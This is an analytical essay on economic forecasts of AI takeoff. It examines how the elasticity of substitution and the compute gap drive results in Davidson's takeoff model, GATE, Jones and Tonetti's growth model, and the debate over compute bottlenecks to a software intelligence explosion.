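ρ should matter less than the compute gap because it affects takeoff only through the help that AI gives to research and the economy. Without that help, the best-guess takeoff would last 14 years instead of 5. Even the most severe bottlenecks would leave some of that help in place, because automation lets researchers concentrate on fewer tasks.

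A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose AI's share of research tasks rises steadily from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and the speed of crossing is proportional to research output. If AIs only keep up with people on each automated task, a 14-year takeoff shrinks to 5.6 years, whatever σ is. With unlimited AIs, it takes the same 5.6 years at a σ of zero, but 4.2 years at 0.3, 3.0 years at 0.5 and 1.8 years at 0.67, Davidson's value. The elasticity can therefore change takeoff time by a factor of about three in this example. The calculation leaves out shortages of equipment and of computing power for experiments, which would lengthen all these times.

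The compute gap has a larger effect. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would cross a hundredfold gap in two or three years and a ten-thousandfold gap in about eight. The same arithmetic gives 17 or 18 years for a hundred-millionfold gap, the widest he considers plausible.

ρ affects the date of full automation in the same indirect way. Davidson's model extends Bio Anchors, an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, but gives earlier dates. He attributes about six years of the difference to the help AI gives before it can do everything, so bottlenecks severe enough to cancel that help would delay full automation by about six years. In his table of scenarios, the date moves from 2038 to 2050 as the compute requirement goes from 10^33 to 10^39 operations and the gap varies with it.

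Ranking parameters one at a time also misses an interaction between ρ and the gap. For a given compute requirement, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation forward, because AI starts to help with research earlier. The benefit of this earlier help depends on ρ. If the tasks left to people severely limit research progress, automating the first 20% or 40% of tasks speeds up research only a little, so a wider gap brings full automation forward by less.

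### Why GDP depends more on the elasticity

Takeoff speed in Davidson's model is a measure of what AI could do rather than of economic output. Takeoff ends once AI can do every cognitive task and there is enough computing power to replace the people doing them, even if a lack of factories keeps GDP from rising much.

The next table shows how far output rises when cognitive work increases and capital stays fixed, using the elasticities implied by Davidson's limits.

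| Cognitive work | GDP, fourfold limit | GDP, sixfold limit | Pace of hardware research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 5.0 | 29 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 6 | 100 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 times as much cognitive work more than doubles the pace of hardware research but adds only 14% to GDP with the fourfold limit, or 26% with the sixfold one. For this reason, the *Takeoff speeds report* also tracks "cognitive output", the number of remote workers needed to match what people and AI do together. This measure leaves out the effect of scarce capital.

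The elasticity in goods production has little effect on AI capability. If AI raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster in the model. But effective compute already grows about threefold a year on average while it crosses the gap, so the extra spending makes little difference. A model with badly wrong values for goods production could still give a reasonable forecast of takeoff speed.

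The same error would make its forecast of GDP under partial automation badly wrong. In the report's simplified version of the model with σ = 1, AI adds about 30 percentage points to annual growth in world output when it does 60% of cognitive tasks and effective compute grows at 100% a year. At that elasticity, each doubling of the number of AIs increases output by the same percentage.

With a lower σ, extra AIs add less as they become abundant. Suppose AIs do ten times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one. If σ is 0.67 both between cognitive tasks and between cognitive work and capital, the 30 points fall to about 9. If both values are 0.3, the 30 points fall to about 0.03. Growth would then have to come from automating more tasks or building more capital, because more computing power for tasks AI already does would add almost nothing.

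Capital accumulates in the full model. Output rises at first because cognitive work earns a large share of income, and the richer economy invests more. Then cognitive work becomes so abundant that its share shrinks, capital limits output, and the extra growth fades. The capital stock takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson thinks this is far too slow, because billions of AIs could design robot factories that build more robot factories. The delay occurs because the model lets AI improve only software and chips.

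Other simplifications make the forecast GDP growth too fast. The model has no delay between developing AI and using it, and displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Davidson thinks the second assumption matters less if AI takes over parts of jobs instead of whole ones, since the same workers can keep doing the rest.

### A borrowed elasticity in GATE

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and later built *GATE*, which has a similar loop between AI, research and computing power. *GATE* also makes it costly to expand computing power or other capital quickly, which limits how fast the economy can build data centres and factories.

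*GATE* takes its default elasticity from the published capital–labour estimates described earlier. This is more systematic than choosing a plausible limit on GDP, as the takeoff model does, and anyone can check it, but the default is too high if those estimates are upper bounds on the task elasticity.

*GATE*'s σ of 0.61 is close to Davidson's 0.67, despite the different methods. In the formula for unlimited AIs, automating half of all tasks raises output 5.8-fold with *GATE*'s value and 8-fold with Davidson's. The agreement only weakly supports either number, since one is largely a guess and the other comes from data on something else.

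Across the range of ρ that *GATE* allows, the same formula gives anything from 2.3-fold to 64-fold. In the documentation, Epoch AI warns that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its general patterns, and that the software sometimes fails to find the correct solution. Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd. This is a sensible way to catch numerical errors, but a small change in ρ does not show how much a forecast depends on it.

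### A forecast with an elasticity of one

Latham-Proença uses a σ of exactly one between tasks. The note is about how much poor countries would lose if AI reached them late, and it documents a calculator whose assumptions readers can change. It describes tasks as complements because skipping any of them reduces output to zero, but at a σ of one, a shortage of one task doesn't limit how far output can grow. If machines do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold.

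Latham-Proença sets out and defends five main inputs, and the elasticity is not one of them. It matters less in this model than it would in Davidson's, because Latham-Proença fixes growth at both ends of the transition, at 2% a year before the AI boom and 18% under full automation. The 18% comes from scenarios by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can replace labour completely. Latham-Proença calls it a published benchmark, not an empirical estimate.

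Between those ends, the calculator multiplies growth by about 1.13 for each additional tenth that AI automates of the tasks people did at the start, then subtracts 5 percentage points for wear on capital. Growth reaches 7.7% a year if AI automates half of those tasks and 12.1% if it automates three quarters.

In the central scenario, AI automates all tasks over 15 years, and a poor country that adopts it ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. If AI automates only three quarters of the tasks, the country ends up with a little over a third.

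The calculator keeps growth at its new level after automation stops, but the note's equations do not imply this when people still do some necessary tasks. As machines become more abundant relative to workers, each new machine adds less to output. Suppose σ is one, machines do 85% of tasks, the capital stock is growing by 12.1% a year, and labour's productivity is growing by 2%. With a constant investment rate and workforce, capital growth falls to about 10% after ten years and 8% after 25. Partial automation can therefore sustain unusually fast growth for decades at this σ. At lower values, growth fades sooner because the tasks people still do limit output more as machines accumulate.

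## The borrowed values in a growth model calibrated on past automation

In the model in the second half of Jones and Tonetti, research makes machines better and firms hand more tasks to them. The paper's historical accounts determine how fast this happens, whereas Davidson's model and *GATE* forecast automation from computing power, which this model leaves out. The parameters below come from the paper's 29 March 2026 version, and the newest simulation results come from slides Jones presented on 1 May 2026.

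### How ideas lead to automation

Each year the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. New ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better too. Once a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, firms automate it. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, output rises, and the fixed share pays for more research.

Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. If Q is the stock of ideas and R is research spending, the model's rule is:

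growth rate of Q = constant × R/Q³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same percentage progress takes eight times as much research, so research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year. This rule comes from a 2020 study of declining research productivity by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb.

In the slower of two scenarios, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.1% better at each task and people 0.5% better. Machines start out much better at some tasks than at others, so they take over the tasks one by one. Rising wages speed this up by making even mediocre machines worth using.

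Research in this model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating the production of goods automates research at the same pace and with the same σ. Jones and Tonetti therefore in effect apply their σ of 0.3 to laboratories too. Davidson gives research its own elasticities, on the view that a shortage of equipment limits research less than it limits factories.

### Where the parameters come from

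| Input | Value in March 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023 | 33%, 55%, 72%, 81% | Historical accounts (a language model's estimates) |
| Capital's share of income in the same years | 35%, 33%, 33%, 42% | Historical accounts (official statistics) |
| Gap between machine and human improvement | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | Historical accounts, given σ |
| Other productivity growth | −0.6% a year, fading to zero | Historical accounts; the fading is an assumption |
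| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.3 | Literature |
| How fast ideas get harder to find | Rule above | Literature |
| Population growth, investment, wear on capital | 1%, 20% of GDP, 5% | Conventional values |
| Human improvement at each task | 0.5% a year | Judgement |
| Growth of ideas in 2020 | 1% a year | Judgement |
| Tasks that machines can never do | Three cases | Judgement |

The historical accounts also depend on σ, as does the fitted curve of how much worse machines are at the hardest tasks. Changing σ only in the simulation therefore combines the new value with historical estimates based on the old one.

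Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% for human improvement by "introspection". The accounts determine only the sum of human improvement and other productivity growth, which is the −0.1% a year of baseline growth reported earlier. The split into +0.5% and −0.6% matters because the negative part fades away in the simulations, which eventually adds at least 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If they had set human improvement at zero, the negative part would have been only −0.1%. In the slower scenario, growth rises by only about 0.5 points between 2020 and 2075. Jones and Tonetti say only that the fading is slow, so it is hard to tell how much of that rise comes from automation.

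### Two calibrations

The first calibration, "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", uses the gap of 3.6 points that Jones and Tonetti found for private business as a whole. In the second, "A.I. as a break with the past", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In the May slides, Jones calls this one "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

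In the March version, σ is 0.3 in both calibrations, so the remaining human tasks hold back output equally strongly in each. The calibration that breaks with the past assumes that machines improve faster, which raises the initial automation rate from 1.7% to about 4% a year.

The second calibration is also milder than its name suggests, because it uses the computer industry's gap between machines and people but leaves out that industry's baseline growth of 9.0% a year. Total factor productivity in computers and electronics grew by 12.8% a year, but income per person in the simulated economy starts out growing by 4.2%.

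In the continuation scenario, growth in income per person starts at 2.0% a year in 2020. In the March version, it reaches 2.5% by 2075 and 2.9% by about 2100, when income is 35% higher than if growth had stayed at 2.0%. Growth is slightly faster in the May version. It reaches 2.6% between about 2060 and 2075, when income is 15% above the 2.0% trend, and 3.0% between about 2080 and 2100, when income is 38% above it.

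The table gives the results for the break with the past. Income is relative to a continued 2% trend.

| Year | Growth, March | Growth, May | Income, March | Income, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | – | – | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

This scenario has US economic growth starting at more than twice its usual rate in 2020, which did not happen. The dates are easier to defend if we read them as the number of years since machines began to improve at this pace. If that improvement began in 2026, the 13% growth that the May slides give for 2040 would arrive in 2046.

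Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them. Bayesian Investor does not accept the upper one as a limit and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

### Three long-run cases

Data on past automation cannot show whether machines will ever manage the very last tasks, so Jones and Tonetti run each calibration three ways.

In the first case, machines have some ability at every task. Wages eventually rise so far that machines are cheaper than workers at all of them. Capital's share of income goes to 100%, and growth explodes, as in the fully automated economy described earlier.

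In the second case, machines can never do 3% of tasks. Capital's share falls to zero, and Baumol's cost disease eventually brings growth down to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate of human improvement.

Income would still be very high by then, because the workers who now cover 19% of tasks would all be working on the last 3%. With the model's formulas and σ = 0.3, this multiplies output per person by about 18, before counting any improvement in the workers. The multiple is about 12 at σ = 0.2 and 69 at σ = 0.5.

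The baseline lies between these two. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36% in the March version. Growth may explode or level off, depending on the other parameters.

In the continuation scenario, the three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so whether machines can eventually do every task, including calming a confused patient at night, has almost no effect on the forecast for this century. It matters much sooner in the break-with-the-past scenario, where income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people.

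### When growth explodes

In the baseline case, the long-run outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi), which measures how strongly growth leads to further growth. If total output rises by 1%, the resulting extra research eventually raises output per person by Φ%.

The continuation scenario sets Φ at 0.95. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year, which adds 1% to total output. The extra research this pays for adds 0.95% to output per person. That increase pays for more research, which adds 0.95 × 0.95%, or 0.90%, and the next round adds 0.86%. The rounds sum to 0.95%/(1 − 0.95), or 19%, so growth in output per person gradually approaches 19% a year.

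If Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. Growth keeps rising, and in the equations output becomes infinite at a definite date. This explosion doesn't require population growth. If Φ is below one, the long-run growth rate is proportional to population growth, so it would be 9.5% instead of 19% if the population grew by half a per cent a year, and zero if the population were constant.

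The 0.95 follows from the parameters. In the long run, ideas grow a third as fast as output. An extra 1% of ideas raises output per person by 0.5% through better workers. Better machines add 4.13% multiplied by the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's, which settles at 36 to 64, or about 0.57. The total is 2.86%, and a third of that is 0.95. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the break with the past.

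The March version appears to misprint μ (mu), which describes how steeply machines' ability falls off across the hardest tasks. Capital's long-run share is 1/(μ(1 − σ)), and the printed μ of 3.46 implies a share of 41% and a Φ of 1.13. The reported 36%, 0.95 and 2.06 all follow from a μ of 3.93, which is the value printed for a neighbouring parameter, so the two were probably swapped. If 3.46 were correct, growth would explode in the continuation scenario as well.

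Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses more familiar quantities:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / output growth

When income shares are stable, output per person grows as fast as labour's effective productivity. The numerator is that growth rate without the −0.6% a year from other causes, which can fade in the simulations. The denominator is growth in total output, including population growth. With 0.5% for human improvement, 1.7% for x and 3% for output growth, σ = 0.3 gives (0.5 + 2.43)/3, or 0.98.

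The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. The fourth column uses the exact formula instead, with μ at 3.93 and every other March parameter unchanged. The last column lists the values Jones and Tonetti got when they recalibrated the whole model, in March for σ = 0.3 and in January for σ = 0.5.

| σ | Φ, approximation | Long-run growth it implies | Φ, exact formula with only σ changed | Φ, full recalibration |
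|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 7% a year | 0.81 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 41% a year | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | Explosive | 1.59 | 1.40 |

The approximation holds the measured automation rate fixed, while the exact formula holds the strength of ideas' effect on machines fixed. A full recalibration refits both to the historical accounts at the new σ. All three methods give a Φ below one when σ is 0.3 and above one when σ is 0.5, but they give different values of Φ at 0.5.

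In the approximation, Φ passes one when σ is 0.32. No historical estimate of σ is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below that. Φ is just as sensitive to the automation rate, x. With σ at 0.3, Φ reaches one if x is 1.75% instead of 1.7%. The average rate since 1950 would be that high if machines did 81.3% of tasks in 2023, instead of the 81% that the language model estimated.

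Near the threshold, even the steady growth rate is not very informative, because it is so sensitive to small differences in Φ. For the same calibration, an approximate Φ of 0.98 implies long-run growth of 41% a year, while the exact value of 0.95 implies 19%.

This matters less for the coming decades than it seems to. Jones and Tonetti offer a rough formula for the number of years until output becomes infinite:

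years ≈ 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

With initial growth of 2%, the formula puts the explosion 1,000 years away for a Φ of 1.05 and 167 years away for a Φ of 1.3. An economy just above the threshold and one just below it look almost the same for generations. The formula is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude. For the break with the past, it gives 23 years, while the explosion takes about 40 in the full simulation.

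σ cannot prevent an explosion in the break with the past. With x at 4%, the approximation gives 1.8 at σ = 0.2 and 2.8 at σ = 0.5. Even at a σ of zero, Φ is 1.5. A lower σ would delay the explosion, but a forecaster who wants to rule it out has to argue that machines will improve more slowly or that some necessary tasks will always need people.

An error in x could also make growth in the continuation scenario much slower. If machines took over tasks half as fast as the language model estimated, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth would be 1.3% a year, which is slower than today. Other causes would then explain more of past growth in the accounts, and the forecast would depend on whether they continued.

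### How the forecasts changed between versions

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti ran the continuation scenario with σ at 0.5. Jones was still presenting those results in February.

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gap between machine and human improvement | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Other productivity growth at the start | −1.5% | −0.6% |
| Growth in 2020 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
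| Growth by about 2100 | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Income relative to trend by about 2100 | 2.45 times | 1.35 times |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Long-run growth in the baseline case | Explosive | 19% a year |

The change in the long-run result matches the approximation's prediction for a lower σ, but several other inputs changed in the same revision. The January simulation used a gap of 5.0 points, below the 6.2 points in the accounts for private business at σ = 0.5, while the March simulation used the figure from the accounts. The negative term was also larger in January, so later growth rose more as that term faded.

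The gains over trend are not directly comparable, because the trends differ. In January, Jones and Tonetti forecast that income in 2060 would be 19% above a path growing at 1.4% a year, or about 2.1 times its 2020 level. In March they reported a gain of 13% by 2060. That date looks too early, since growth that reaches only 2.5% by 2075 produces a gain of less than 10% by 2060 and roughly 13% by 2075. Even with the smaller gain, income in 2060 is at least 2.3 times its 2020 level, because growth starts from 2.0%. The March version, which has the lower σ, therefore forecasts higher income in 2060. By 2100 the January forecast is higher, at about 7.5 times the 2020 level compared with 6.6.

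The January version had no computer-industry calibration. Jones and Tonetti instead tested a one-time, permanent 25% increase in research productivity from AI. This raised income in 2040 from 4% to 22% above trend, and growth in that year from 1.8% to 2.7%. They admit that the 25% is somewhat arbitrary, but the test shows that a modest change in research productivity can matter more over twenty years than whether Φ is above or below one.

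Jones does not give σ in the May slides, but Bayesian Investor describes a version of the paper with σ at 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040, the same growth figure as in the slides. If the slides use that version, σ fell from 0.3 to 0.2 between March and May, while forecast growth for 2040 in the faster scenario rose from 9.6% to 13.0%. A lower σ alone would have slowed growth, so other inputs must have changed enough to more than offset it.

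## The elasticity between computing power and researchers in AI development

If AI systems take over AI research, a laboratory could soon have the equivalent of millions of researchers, while its stock of chips would grow much more slowly. Researchers need chips for experiments, such as training a small model to test an idea. If extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, they improve the software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress then keeps accelerating without new hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress speeds up at first and then stalls.

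The usual model combines the two inputs in a CES function:

F = [γ·C^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is total research input, C is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (people and AIs together), and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. When σ is below one and C stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise F only to a ceiling. If c is compute's share of research spending, the earlier formula for automated tasks gives:

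F′/F = (1/c)^(σ/(1 − σ))

At a σ of one or more, there is no ceiling.

C covers only the chips that run experiments. Laboratories also use chips to train the models they release and to run AI researchers, which adds to L. Laboratories can move chips between these uses, but an argument about one kind of compute may not apply to the others.

### The manufacturing value in AI research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* says that no good estimate of this elasticity exists and turns to estimates from other industries, such as the 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval's 2014 paper gives for capital and labour in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that at this value, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

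The ceiling depends on compute's share of laboratories' research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is 59% to 75%, or about two thirds. With σ at 0.7 and a share of two thirds, the ceiling is 1.5^2.33, or 2.6, so unlimited researchers would raise research input only 2.6-fold. Progress would speed up by less than that if the researchers duplicated each other's work. The ceiling is 3.4 if compute's share is 59% and 2.0 if it is 75%.

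| σ | ρ | Ceiling if compute is half of spending | Ceiling if compute is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |

These limits apply to the pace of research, not to how far software can improve. Epoch AI does not show how it gets from 0.7 to "less than an order of magnitude", but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed research input produces slower and slower growth. If research input jumps 2.6-fold and stays there, growth returns to its starting rate once efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.6^r, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimates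 of r as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The burst of fast progress would therefore improve efficiency three- to sixfold. If compute were half of research spending, the improvement would be 8- to 21-fold, so the claim depends on the spending share as well as on σ.

It is also unclear which manufacturing figure is the right comparison. The elasticity of 0.7 is for manufacturing as a whole. The values for single plants are lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, and would put the ceiling at 1.5 or less. A single laboratory looks more like a plant, but the whole field looks more like manufacturing as a whole because it can also shift work from one laboratory or method to another.

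Epoch AI notes that better programming tools have already automated much of the coding that research needs, without dramatically accelerating research. This suggests that research tasks are complements, but Epoch AI accepts that it is not direct evidence about experiments.

### Davidson's case for a higher elasticity

Tom Davidson used a guess for this elasticity in his 2023 takeoff model. He replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he gives the two inputs equal weight and rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. He also quotes a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates of ρ, equivalent to Knoblach and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, and gives seven reasons to expect a higher value in AI research.

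Two of them are that the estimates are messy and that they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. Both are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but neither is a reason to expect a higher value. Gechert and colleagues' correction for publication bias lowers the average, and an elasticity can fall as one input becomes abundant, as in the economy of accountants and bricklayers.

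Davidson also points out that elasticities tend to be higher in the long run, because people invent methods that use whatever has become abundant. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. But the 0.7 estimate already includes much long-run adjustment, and in Oberfield and Raval's model further invention never raises σ above one. AIs would also need experiments to find out which new research methods work.

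Davidson imagines an extreme case in which AIs replace experiments entirely by reasoning through a neural network's calculations instead of running the network. He does not consider this feasible. It would also not save chips, because the AIs' reasoning runs on chips too and would presumably need far more of them than the experiments.

Factory studies measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. In the CES function, a smarter researcher counts as several ordinary ones, so the ceiling doesn't change. Intelligence raises the ceiling only if smarter researchers learn more from each experiment, which seems likely to some extent.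 The survey also suggests a higher ceiling, since a sixfold gain would be impossible under a ceiling of 2.6, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

A more serious problem for Epoch AI's argument is that the supply of experiments may not be fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If better software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research input doubles whatever the elasticity σ is, just as the automated restaurant could double its meals.

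Sceptics can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency does not increase their number if laboratories keep training the largest models they can. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress has not slowed. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which could have made up for the fall. Davidson also thinks that researchers could extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

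Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Small experiments would miss much of the scale-dependent gain unless researchers can predict it from a trend across experiments of several small sizes.

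Davidson also estimates the ceiling first and derives ρ from it. He considered what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software, and discussed this with AI researchers. He concluded that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ of at least 0.83. As in his 2023 model, he chooses the parameter to fit his judgement about the result. The conversion also depends on his use of equal weights. If compute takes two thirds of spending, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which he would consider implausible, and a ceiling of 32 requires a σ of about 0.9.

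His last argument is that some routes to better AI may need few large experiments, such as building better tools around existing models or using AI to produce training data. Laboratories need only one such route to work. But that route would also have to allow large improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some kinds of improvement have low limits. For example, low-level software that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

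Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. He thinks it makes little difference at first whether ρ is −0.2 or 0, but with his equal weights, a thousandfold increase in research labour already raises research input 10-fold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0.

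### An estimate from four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity with data from AI laboratories instead of factories. The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The paper reports 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, although the years it lists add up to 25.

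Much of the data consists of rough estimates. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook and include people who do no research. Financial statements give average pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They measured the price of compute as the rental cost per operation of the chips each laboratory probably had.

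The measure of research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu added up the estimated training compute of each laboratory's models in each year and assumed that research used a third as much. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every laboratory in every year.

Their main regression works like the earlier one for factories, but replaces capital per worker with research compute per employee, and relative wages with pay relative to the price of compute. It gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

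The other version replaces research compute with the number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which is research compute divided by training compute, because experiments may have to grow as the largest models grow. This adds training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

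An example with invented numbers shows how measuring compute in frontier experiments instead of operations can reverse the result. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth, pay stays the same, staff doubles, and both training and research compute grow a thousandfold. Research compute per employee rises 500-fold while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, which implies a σ of 2.7. But each frontier experiment now needs a thousand times as many operations, so it costs 100 times as much. The laboratory can run the same number of experiments as before, so experiments per employee halve while their price relative to pay rises a hundredfold, which implies a σ of 0.15.

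In both versions, laboratories spend a growing share of their research budget on compute. This would happen if compute and researchers are substitutes and compute is getting cheaper, or if they are complements and experiments are getting more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the methods.

| Sample or method | σ, research compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
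| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate outside causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the estimates based on research compute are less robust than that suggests. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which is below one and gives a ceiling of about 30 if compute takes two thirds of spending. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out complements either.

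The regression also has no term for changing productivity, so if each researcher learned to handle more computing power, that would appear as substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this risk and use local wages to reduce it.

The frontier version has a different weakness, which is that its data always put research compute at a third of training compute. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes, and σ depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about nine times as much of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 as final training runs did. Using the wrong ratio affects σ only if the true ratio changed over time. In the example above, σ would be 0.39 if the number of frontier experiments had fallen to a third, and slightly negative if it had tripled.

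Adding training compute to the regression lowers σ sharply, but this is weak evidence for either version. Whitfill and Wu see it as an argument for the frontier version, because σ should not change if research compute is the right measure. But research compute is by construction a fixed fraction of training compute, so the added variable automatically explains most of the variation.

### What an explosion would require

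Whitfill and Wu also work out when software progress would become explosive if AI could fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. With σ above one, the condition is that r exceeds one, meaning that doubling research input more than doubles efficiency. With σ below one, each improvement would have to make the next so much easier that even a fixed human workforce could set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

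A σ of one removes the ceiling but does not guarantee an explosion. Research labour then counts only in proportion to its share of spending, so r multiplied by that share must exceed one for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at a third, which cuts the estimates of r for vision and language models to 0.42 and 0.63. Even if labour's share were half, the language-model figure would be 0.95, still below one. Davidson thinks returns at a σ of one are comfortably high enough for an explosion, so he would still disagree with Ho and Whitfill even if everyone accepted the same σ.

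All of these conditions assume that better software does not reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If it reduces that requirement as fast as it multiplies AI researchers, the condition is again that r exceeds one, whatever σ is.

### Newer models of AI research

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. Their model has separate terms for compute used to train AI, run experiments and run AI researchers. They examine how much a small improvement in AI raises research productivity today, so they don't have to choose a value for σ. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%.

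Staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive in early 2026, after AI had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025. That is a 9% productivity gain per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also believe the gain per point has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The elasticity would still affect how long such an acceleration lasted, because it determines how quickly the benefit of better AI shrinks as experiments become the scarce input.

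An alternative calculation in the same paper uses the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. Given the paper's estimates of the value of better AI relative to more AI, this share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. No laboratory has published its share. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

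Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to be informative. If compute takes two thirds of spending, twice the researchers would raise research input by 20% at a σ of 0.5, 26% at a σ of one and 30% at Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58. Managers could hardly tell these gains apart. With ten times the researchers, the gains would be 43%, 115% and 218%.

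Even with plenty of chips, laboratories might struggle to divide research among millions of AIs and combine the results. In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Phil Trammell argues that this could delay an explosion. A high σ between compute and labour would not remove that limit.

Tadepalli's model of AI research uses an elasticity (σ) of 0.61 between research tasks, the default that *GATE* took from capital–labour estimates. He says that no direct estimate exists and allows values from 0 to 0.83.

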